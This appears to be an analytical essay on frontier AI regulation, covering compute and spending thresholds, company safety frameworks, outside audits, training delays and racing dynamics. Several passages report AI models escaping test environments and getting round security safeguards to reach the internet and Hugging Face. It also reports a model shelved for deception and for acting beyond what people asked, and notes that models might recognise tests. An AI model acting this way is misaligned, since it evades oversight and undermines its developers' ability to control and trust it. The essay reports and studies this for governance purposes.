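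How much these gaps matter depends on the type of harm. If losing control of an AI system requires the most capable models, the American cut-off probably covers nearly all of the few companies that could lose control of one. It does much worse for cybercrime. Of the four companies whose open-weight models appear in the lag estimates, only Amazon is clearly above the revenue line. The other three, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Z.ai and DeepSeek, are Chinese, so an American state would have trouble enforcing its law against them even if they were above it.

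### Why training compute tracks danger imperfectly

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the problems with compute thresholds, using as its main example SB 1047, a California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering. o1 beat other frontier models at mathematics and coding. In many comparisons, so did o1-mini, a much smaller model that almost certainly used too little training compute for the bill to cover it.

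Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they use more computing power after training. The same model can therefore be more or less capable depending on how much its user spends on running it, and training compute doesn't capture this. A group of small models working in parallel raises the same problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether dozens or hundreds of them are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

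Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge sample of the internet, also takes a smaller share of training compute than it once did. It used to take about 99%, but by 2025 outside estimates put the later stages of training at 10–20%, and many observers expected that share to grow. California includes the later stages when it counts compute. But if they add more capability per operation than pretraining does, even a complete count will understate what a model can do.

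Fixed compute thresholds become less accurate over time in two ways. First, they miss more dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the compute needed to reach some dangerous capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. A capability that first takes 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, just above the European threshold, and 3.7 × 10²⁴ a year after that, below both thresholds. Second, as computing power gets cheaper, more companies train models above the thresholds, including models well behind the frontier, so a smaller share of the models covered pose the newest dangers.

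Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a follower avoid much of the cost of reaching a capability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) assumes that Chinese companies distil American models. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to address this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million in compute. A regulator would still have to prove where the training data came from.

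Even counting the operations is hard. Lawmakers have to decide whether to count work lost when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether to count the compute that one model uses to write training data for another. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a legislature could answer such questions, but they expect states to answer them differently and companies to stay just below the threshold.

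### Covering companies instead of models

They propose regulating the company instead. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and leave open what covered companies should have to do. The options range from publishing information about their riskiest activities to constant inspection, as at nuclear plants.

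Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. Regulators watch a bank as an institution because its products can become dangerous overnight if something goes wrong inside it, whereas they can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that many AI risks also arise in the company as a whole. For example, an employee might sabotage its security, a foreign government might steal a training method, or two models that are fairly safe separately might be dangerous together. A rule about individual models also has to define what counts as a new model, which is awkward when developers constantly modify and combine old ones.

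Regulators could use dangerous capabilities themselves as the trigger for regulation, which would avoid proxies. But a company could then escape regulation by not looking for such capabilities. This incentive matters, since the test-environment escapes of 2026 came to light partly because Anthropic searched its own records.

Those escapes also support the case for covering companies. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Anthropic also has a model for internal use only, Model 2, which it describes as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). A law that applies when a company releases a model would miss both. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, but The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a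 research exemption puts such testing beyond the AI Act. A company-based law wouldn't need to settle whether testing counts as research.

A spending trigger would also cover a start-up with billions of dollars in investment and no product, which California's revenue test exempts from the law's heaviest duties. It would work less well for followers. Z.ai spent about 2.2 billion yuan, or roughly $300 million, on research and development in 2024, according to its stock market prospectus. Its spending has grown quickly since, but a follower that learns cheaply from others could stay below $1 billion for years. Spending, like compute, is a proxy for danger. Its main advantages are that it is easier to measure and goes out of date more slowly.

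Ball and Ramakrishnan reply to two objections. The first is that a developer might avoid oversight by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. They answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few companies near the frontier, an attempt would be obvious. The second, which worries them more, is that dangerous capabilities might spread to many developers behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer beyond making critical infrastructure harder to attack, but argue that the leading companies would still need special oversight. When they wrote in 2025, this spread was a possible future. Open-weight models are now four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking, so much of the spread has already happened for cybercrime, though not clearly for biological weapons.

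California's law is already a compromise between the two approaches. It uses training compute to determine which developers it might cover and revenue to determine which have the heaviest duties. Many of those duties concern the company's conduct, including its internal use of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step.

### What have company tests and outside reviews changed?

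Identifying the riskiest developers reduces harm only if overseeing them works. If frontier developers account for half of the expected harm, a law covers 90% of that half, and oversight cuts the covered risk by a fifth, the law prevents 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 9%, of the total expected harm. The effect of oversight is the least certain of these numbers, because nobody has run a trial and the available evidence covers what companies did, not how much harm followed.

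The clearest case of a test changing a decision is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. The decision meant giving up a launch planned for October of a model that OpenAI had expected to be a major improvement at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

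This case is weaker evidence for outside oversight, because OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself. Less cautious managers could have lowered the standard. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It reported in its announcement that the new model did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The decision may have kept the products on sale from becoming less safe without making them much safer.

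Outside reviewers have said more about Anthropic. In August 2026 the company published a long assessment of the risks from its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and found the company's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. Anthropic's monitoring also looked weaker in light of material the company had left out of the public version.

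This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but did neither. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers had much more access to private data. They again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that by mid-July Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

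An outside reviewer can therefore reach and publish conclusions that are unwelcome to a company. But Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from the work. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The two reviews suggest that these ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic, but they don't answer the point about authority, because METR could have done no more than report a high risk if it had found one.

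Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an auditor needs a standard claim to check and an accepted way of checking it, and that neither exists for the risk of losing control of AI. More independence wouldn't solve this problem. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. An AI evaluator may also find something wrong and not know how to fix it, whereas medical screening programmes began with a treatment that someone had tried.

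### Do companies follow their own safety frameworks?

Most frontier developers have published a framework that lists dangerous capabilities and what the company will do when a model has them. Evidence on whether they follow these frameworks comes mostly from the companies themselves, and Anthropic has disclosed the most.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the assessment, points out that Anthropic revealed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automatic filters) that guard against help with known chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap until then and had to revise a past risk rating. It also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and staff let the test continue. In both cases a documented safeguard failed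 in practice, and a reader of the framework could not have known.

A company can also change its framework. The table of contents in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Updating a threshold may be reasonable when the old one measured the wrong thing, but it makes compliance hard to judge, because a company can avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. One is that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped the commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Another is that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with nothing binding about internal use. Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended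 both changes as necessary for flexibility.

The second framework may be a side effect of regulation. California requires a large developer to follow whatever framework it publishes, so a developer that promises less has fewer legal obligations. Lawmakers could avoid this by writing minimum commitments into the law, but that would require settled methods, which Cotra says do not exist.

Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety in the past year, including strict filters against biological misuse and a delay in releasing Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that these were real sacrifices, but suspects that other considerations forced the company to make several of them. The evidence is consistent with companies keeping many of their promises, sometimes making real sacrifices to do so, and revising the ones that become too restrictive. It covers only two companies in any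 detail, and both are unusually open about their failures.

### How much time do the delays buy?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. The company wants the time to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. It is also holding new frontier models back from the public until it has better filters against misuse. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful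 models, in September, but Lotz notes that it did so after an internal model had got round security safeguards to reach the internet.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both claims can be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead in six weeks without much change in when someone first builds a dangerous model. The delay stops only one kind of work, and the company's researchers continue the rest, so most of the progress expected in those weeks still happens.

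The same forecasting model allows a comparison with other proposals.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone it delays | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| The same 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
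| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

In Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), each day of waiting delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by more than two days, because the wait applies to one new model after another and the lost time adds up. The total delay isn't longer because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. On these figures, his proposed wait would add a third of a year.

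Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check this, and cap the share used to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid self-improvement of AI by a year, which they think is probably still too little time. A longer delay would need a tighter cap.

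All of these estimates come from one research group or its model, so their agreement isn't independent support. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. The waiting-period figures also assume that the rule applies throughout the period of fast progress and, for the 60–90-day version, to every small improvement, which he calls generous. A delay could also have benefits besides lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay will be worth far more than two or three days. Nobody has published a way to measure that benefit.

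### Government access before release

A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary arrangement for AI companies to give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events as licensing in practice.

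No company safety framework or outside review has had such an immediate effect, but it is much harder to say whether this oversight made anyone safer. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders can't tell what the officials test for or whether they have found anything a company had missed.

Access before release also comes too late for some risks. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that a dangerous model can leak or be stolen while it is still inside the company. Tests may also miss capabilities that appear only when people add tools or train the model further, and a sufficiently advanced model might recognise a test and behave differently. The Hugging Face break-in happened during the company's own testing, so a government examination at release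 would have come too late to prevent it. Checks before release are better suited to preventing misuse by customers, who can't use a closed model until the company offers it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a federal law that would apply earlier, requiring companies to assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as an employee. A much stronger model could not help build the next one until a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, had passed. The government could block any release, internal use or training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

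Each of these measures would address a weakness in the current arrangements. Mandatory evaluators would have some of the authority that Gyges says METR lacks, and duties at the start of training would cover models like Anthropic's Model 2. Lifland supports the risk assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators, and agrees that the government should be able to block models, despite many problems with such a power. But his group wants to go further, pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiating with China, because it doubts that a year or two will be enough to learn how to make superintelligence safe. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The plan is still only an outline, and it covers only frontier companies.

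### Do such rules entrench the leading companies?

Howard (2023) made the best-known case against this approach in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is impossible to misuse, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. Regulators who insist on safe models will therefore restrict the public to a limited service, while people inside a few companies keep the full version, use it to build better ones, and become extremely powerful if AI does. Licensing would make this worse, because newcomers would need permission to compete and the companies would try to capture the licensing board. Howard would instead regulate risky uses of AI and protect sensitive places such as laboratories.

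Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules about use can burden far more businesses. Under a 2025 Texas bill, a company that used a language model to help draft a job description might have had to write a risk plan. A high enough spending threshold exempts small developers, which protects ordinary start-ups but does less for a company about to cross it. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. Duties that increase in steps would reduce the problem.

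Howard also argued that developing a model can't cause harm, since a model does nothing until someone uses it. The escapes of 2026 make this hard to defend. He could answer that running a test is a kind of use, but a law about use would then have to cover what happens inside the companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to do.

His worry about unequal access has held up better. Anthropic now has a model that only its own staff can use, and it has held back the general release of others. Rules that restrict only what companies release would widen the gap in access between their staff and everyone else. The waiting period and embedded evaluators in Amodei's outline also apply to internal use, so they would narrow the gap somewhat, although a company's staff would still get the strongest models first.

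*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Suspicion is reasonable when a company proposes the rules for its own industry. Before the November essay, Anthropic had circulated a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Calvin complained that it set an enormously high bar for blocking a model. But the November outline is less convenient for the company. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's position that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection from its smaller rivals would have little reason to ask for either.

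The June order is closer to what Howard feared. Officials can keep a model off the market for reasons they don't publish, and a company on good terms with the administration may have less trouble with this than one that isn't. Amodei's outline would give the government even broader power to block models, but would require a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

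## Does one developer's risk depend on what the others do?

The case for overseeing frontier developers has so far rested mainly on the harm their own models might do. But AI developers also copy one another, train models on one another's outputs and hurry because their rivals are hurrying, so a careless release by one company can raise the risk from many others, and a good safety method can lower it. Rose could count his patients separately because heart disease isn't contagious. Infectious disease is a closer comparison, because treating one patient also protects the people that patient would have infected.

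### When a few cases cause most of the spread

Epidemiologists measure contagion with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. But the average can hide large differences in how many people each infected person infects. By 27 February 2020, Australia had 20 confirmed COVID-19 cases caught abroad and only 3 caught locally, while South Korea had 17 imported cases and at least 605 local ones. If every infected person had passed the virus to two or three others, Australia would probably have had many more local cases.

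Endo, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*, fitted a model to such counts from 43 countries and estimated that about 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of further infections. Countries differed in how many cases they detected, but the researchers' simulations suggested that missed cases did not explain the result. Contact tracers in Shenzhen, China, had found much less concentrated spread. Endo and colleagues suspected the tracers had missed some of the largest clusters, but the 10% figure may still be too low.

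If it is right, targeting looks very attractive. Suppose R is 2.5. Preventing all transmission from the most infectious 10% would cut R to 0.5, and the outbreak would die out. A measure that affected everyone equally would have to prevent 60% of all transmission to bring R down to 1. But the targeted programme has to reach most of its group. If it stopped only half of their transmission, R would be 1.5 and the outbreak would keep growing.

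*Chopping the tail* (Kain, Childs and colleagues, 2020) simulated this kind of control in five American urban areas. It tracked how much each infected person transmitted in each four-hour period. In Los Angeles and Seattle, removing the top 1% of these transmission rates with 75% efficiency was enough to stop epidemic growth, even with social distancing partly relaxed. The simulation assumed, but did not test, that governments could prevent those bursts of transmission, for instance by banning large indoor gatherings.

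A ban on gatherings doesn't require anyone to know who the superspreaders are. Nielsen, Sneppen and Simonsen (2023), in *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases*, point out that identifying them in advance is often practically impossible. Closing concert halls and bars still works, because most infected people infect few others unless they have many contacts. The same closures might do little against a disease that spreads more evenly, such as influenza. So when transmission is concentrated, a measure that applies to everybody can be the better choice, provided it acts on the places where the concentration arises.

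Targeting also has a weakness when a disease spreads easily. Zhao, Chong and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing superspreading potential of infectious disease*, split R into a part that is the same for everyone and a part that varies between people. They compared two ways of cutting R by the same amount: population-wide control, which reduced both parts in proportion, and high-risk control, which reduced only the variable part. High-risk control was better at preventing superspreading events, but population-wide control was better at preventing outbreaks of more than 100 cases when R was high and the cut was small.

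A worked case with their formula shows why. In this case R is 3, 30% of it is the same for everyone, and the rest varies as widely as Zhao and colleagues assumed for COVID-19. Without control, one case has about a 62% chance of starting an outbreak that doesn't die out. A 20% cut in R lowers this to 57% if it targets high-risk people and to 50% if it applies to everyone. Outbreaks that die out usually do so early, when the first few people happen to infect nobody. About 27% of infected people infect nobody after the targeted cut, compared with 31% after the general one, because the targeted cut doesn't reduce the part of transmission that everyone shares. If the cut is large enough to bring R below 1, targeting becomes the better way to avoid a large outbreak. Both strategies cut R by the same amount in this comparison, but in practice a targeted programme might achieve a larger cut for the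 same effort.

In the analogy with disease, an "infection" in AI would be one developer picking up a dangerous capability or a careless habit from another. Nobody has estimated R, the average number of developers each one would infect. If most of the spread comes from a few companies that release model weights, controlling those companies could stop much of it. But if developers can learn the same thing from dozens of papers, model outputs and former employees, a slightly stricter rule for a few leading companies will delay the spread but probably not prevent it.

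### How risk and good practice spread

| Route | What another developer gets | Who can limit the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights | A working model that it can modify | The original developer, but only before release |
| Stolen weights | A working model, possibly a more capable one than anyone has released | The original developer, through better security |
| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's skill, learned from its outputs | The original developer, by restricting access |
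| Published methods | A recipe, which still takes compute and skilled staff to follow | Researchers and their employers, before publication |
| Copied safety practice | A way to reduce risk that someone else has tried | Each developer, by choosing whether to adopt it |
| Competitive pressure | A reason to hurry | No developer acting alone |

Through the first four routes, work at the frontier can increase risk elsewhere. Four months after OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model, R1, and published an account of its training. Other developers could then start from the weights, the training method or both. An estimate of OpenAI's risk that covered only its own products would miss the risk it contributed to through R1, although DeepSeek might well have found the method anyway.

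Safety practices can also spread between developers. Anthropic published a framework for dangerous capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order is consistent with copying, but governments were also pressing all three companies for such commitments. Amodei describes hiring as another mechanism. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic improves its rivals, and a company can become more interested in a practice without adopting it.

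He also acknowledges that a leading company can pull the others towards better practice with more force, but that by being ahead it also speeds up the whole field. Safety work at a frontier developer could therefore help followers while the same company's capability research makes them more dangerous. The net effect depends on whether followers copy the safety work or the capability research more readily, and they have stronger commercial reasons to copy the capability research.

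One developer's weak safeguards can lead a more careful developer to weaken its own. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This policy is sensible if a safeguard no longer protects anyone once a rival offers the same capability without it.

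### Base models as a third target

Many developers fine-tune an open-weight base model, training it further for their own purpose, instead of training a large model from scratch. When Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in April 2025, it said that developers had already created more than 100,000 models from the Qwen family on Hugging Face. The figure is Alibaba's own, and many of those models probably have hardly any users. It also doesn't show what share of all derived models are based on Qwen, or how many of them are dangerous. Still, it shows how many models can depend on one company's decisions.

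This suggests that safety effort could target the few companies whose base models others build on, rather than frontier developers or the whole field. Suppose 1,000 developers each adapt a base model, and 600 of them use models from the same two companies. Persuading those two companies to remove hazardous biology texts from their training data would affect 600 derived models, while persuading 60 of the smaller developers to be careful would affect only 60 and might take much more work.

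The makers of popular base models are also easier to identify than COVID-19 superspreaders, because they publicize their models. The main difficulty is timing, since once a model's weights are public, a better policy at the original company protects only people who use its next model. Anyone who fine-tunes a base model can also weaken its refusals, so safeguards that rely on refusals may not survive in derived versions. Leaving a dangerous skill out of the model is more durable, but harder to do without also losing useful knowledge.

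Platforms such as Hugging Face are a little like the concert halls in Nielsen and colleagues' argument, because a rule about which models a platform will host could affect many developers without anyone having to predict which are careless. A determined developer could still share the files elsewhere, so such a rule would reduce casual spread more than deliberate misuse.

### Weakest link, best shot or total effort

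Even where nothing passes between developers, their efforts can combine in different ways. *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, sets out the main cases. If each resident of a low-lying island builds a stretch of the sea wall, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so protection depends on the weakest link. If several anti-missile batteries fire at a single incoming missile, only the best shot matters. Economists more often assume summation, where every contribution adds to the total, as when many households each cut their pollution.

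| How efforts combine | What determines protection | AI problems that roughly fit |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The least careful developer that has the capability | Keeping a model that could help make a pathogen away from the public; preventing theft of a capability that several companies hold |
| Best shot | The most successful developer or researcher | Inventing a reliable way to align advanced models |
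| Summation | Everyone's efforts added together | Reducing sexual deepfakes and harm to vulnerable chatbot users |

Cybercrime falls between summation and weakest link. Each developer's safeguards would prevent some crime if criminals always used the model they already had, but criminals can switch. When nine of ten equally capable models refuse to help with an attack, most criminals may turn to the tenth, and the nine refusals prevent only the crimes of people who don't bother to look for it.

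Loss of control is closer to a summation problem than a weakest-link problem, even though one failure could harm everyone. If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. Eliminating the risk at one developer lowers the total only to 8.6%, while halving the risk at all ten lowers it to 4.9%. If one developer instead has a 10% chance and the other nine have 1%, the total is 17.8%, and reducing the riskiest developer's chance to 1% removes almost half of it. The best target depends on how much risk varies between developers, as it did with Rose's patients.

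Best-shot problems give the clearest reason to concentrate effort, because one good attempt to solve alignment may be worth more than ten mediocre ones. The developers with the most capable models may be best placed to make that attempt, though an outside research group could also succeed. The solution then has to reach everyone who needs it. If a single developer could still cause a catastrophe by ignoring it, getting it adopted is a weakest-link problem.

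### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition might affect safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins the race. Its AI is safe with probability s, and everyone loses if it isn't.

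A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. In the simplest version, the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Each then does best by choosing

s = μ / (n × e)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

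A team with more rivals has less to lose by cutting corners on safety. A small cut raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut makes its own AI more dangerous only if it wins, which with n teams happens one time in n. The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is at its maximum.

| Number of teams | Safety matters as much as capability (μ = 1) | Capability matters much more (μ = 4) |
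|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |

Halving enmity doubles the safety level, so five teams with μ = 1 would have a 60% chance of disaster instead of 80%. Information can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams and μ = 4, the risk is zero if the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. It rises to about 23% if both know exactly how far apart they are, because a team with a narrow lead has to cut corners on safety to keep it.

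The model is too simple for these percentages to be forecasts. It has one winner, no customers who might prefer a safer product, no regulators, and no way for teams to make a binding agreement. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. The finding that more teams raise the risk has an exception. If each team knows its own capability and enmity is very low, adding a team can slightly reduce the risk, because the best of many teams is likely to be more capable and can be more cautious. The model is useful because it shows how each team can behave sensibly and the total risk can still be much higher than any of them would want.

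A small extension of the model helps with another worry, that sharing safety knowledge might just encourage racers to take more risk. With five teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 20%. If a researcher gives them all a technique that adds 10 percentage points of safety without slowing them down, each team's best response is to cut its own precautions by 10 points and go faster. Total safety is still 20%, so the chance of disaster remains 80%. If the technique instead halves how much each point of safety slows a team down, the teams choose 40% and the risk falls to 60%. A technique that adds 50 points without slowing teams down also lowers the risk, to 50%, because teams have only 20 points of their own precautions to cut.

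Something similar may happen on the roads. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety features by driving less carefully, which cancelled the benefit. Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. In the AI example, too, the benefit disappears completely only if teams care about nothing but the race and its outcome. Still, the example gives some reason to prefer safety research that lets teams be careful without losing as much speed over research that makes everyone modestly safer, if funders can tell the two apart.

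### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

The same five-team race shows why a company might hesitate to slow down alone. If one team raises its safety level from 20% to 50% and the others don't, its chance of winning drops from 20% to about 3%. The chance of disaster falls only from 80% to 79%, because a less careful team almost always wins. If all five move to 50%, each keeps its 20% chance of winning and the chance of disaster falls to 50%.

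In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to stop even if rivals continued, as one would expect of a company in such a race, though Amodei's stated reason was flexibility. But the model underestimates companies' willingness to give up some speed on their own. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic later postponed a training run, without any agreement that rivals would do the same. An open-ended promise to stop while rivals continue is a much larger commitment.

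In "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement, employees of the leading companies urged the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. They cited "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported more than 1,200 signatures from staff at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. A company gives up far less when its staff sign a letter than when it delays a product, so the statement is better evidence that staff see competitive pressure as a problem than that their employers would accept a solution.

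*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to the speed of progress, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators matter for the later steps because a company has little reason to honour a limit if it can't tell whether its rivals do. Knowledge about rivals therefore helps to sustain an agreement, whereas in the race model it can intensify the race when no agreement is possible.

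In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) was unimpressed that the proposal came from Anthropic, which he argued was already winning the race. He also asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A company in front would benefit from a rule that slowed everyone equally, because it would keep its lead. The rule could still be good for safety, but the leader's interest in it is a good reason for someone else to write it.

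American competition law is another obstacle to an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but when competitors agree to restrict output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied these rules to four versions of a scheme in which developers pause after a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities.

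| Version | What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to stop certain work when any of their models fails | High, because a court could treat it as an automatic violation |
| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with one auditor, who tells all of them to pause if a model fails | Uncertain, though independent tests might persuade a court to weigh the benefits |
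| Legal requirement | They pause because the law requires it | None |

The form of coordination that companies can most safely adopt without new legislation also does the least in the race model. A legal requirement would solve both problems for the companies it covered. Joint testing and sharing information about incidents are easier to defend than a pause, because they don't directly limit what anyone sells. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

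On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

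The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are false. They accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to the companies doing so together (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). In the five-team example, slowing down together rather than separately lowers the chance of disaster from 79% to 50%. But the plaintiffs have a point about accountability, because private companies that can agree to slow down for safety can also use safety as an excuse to compete less.

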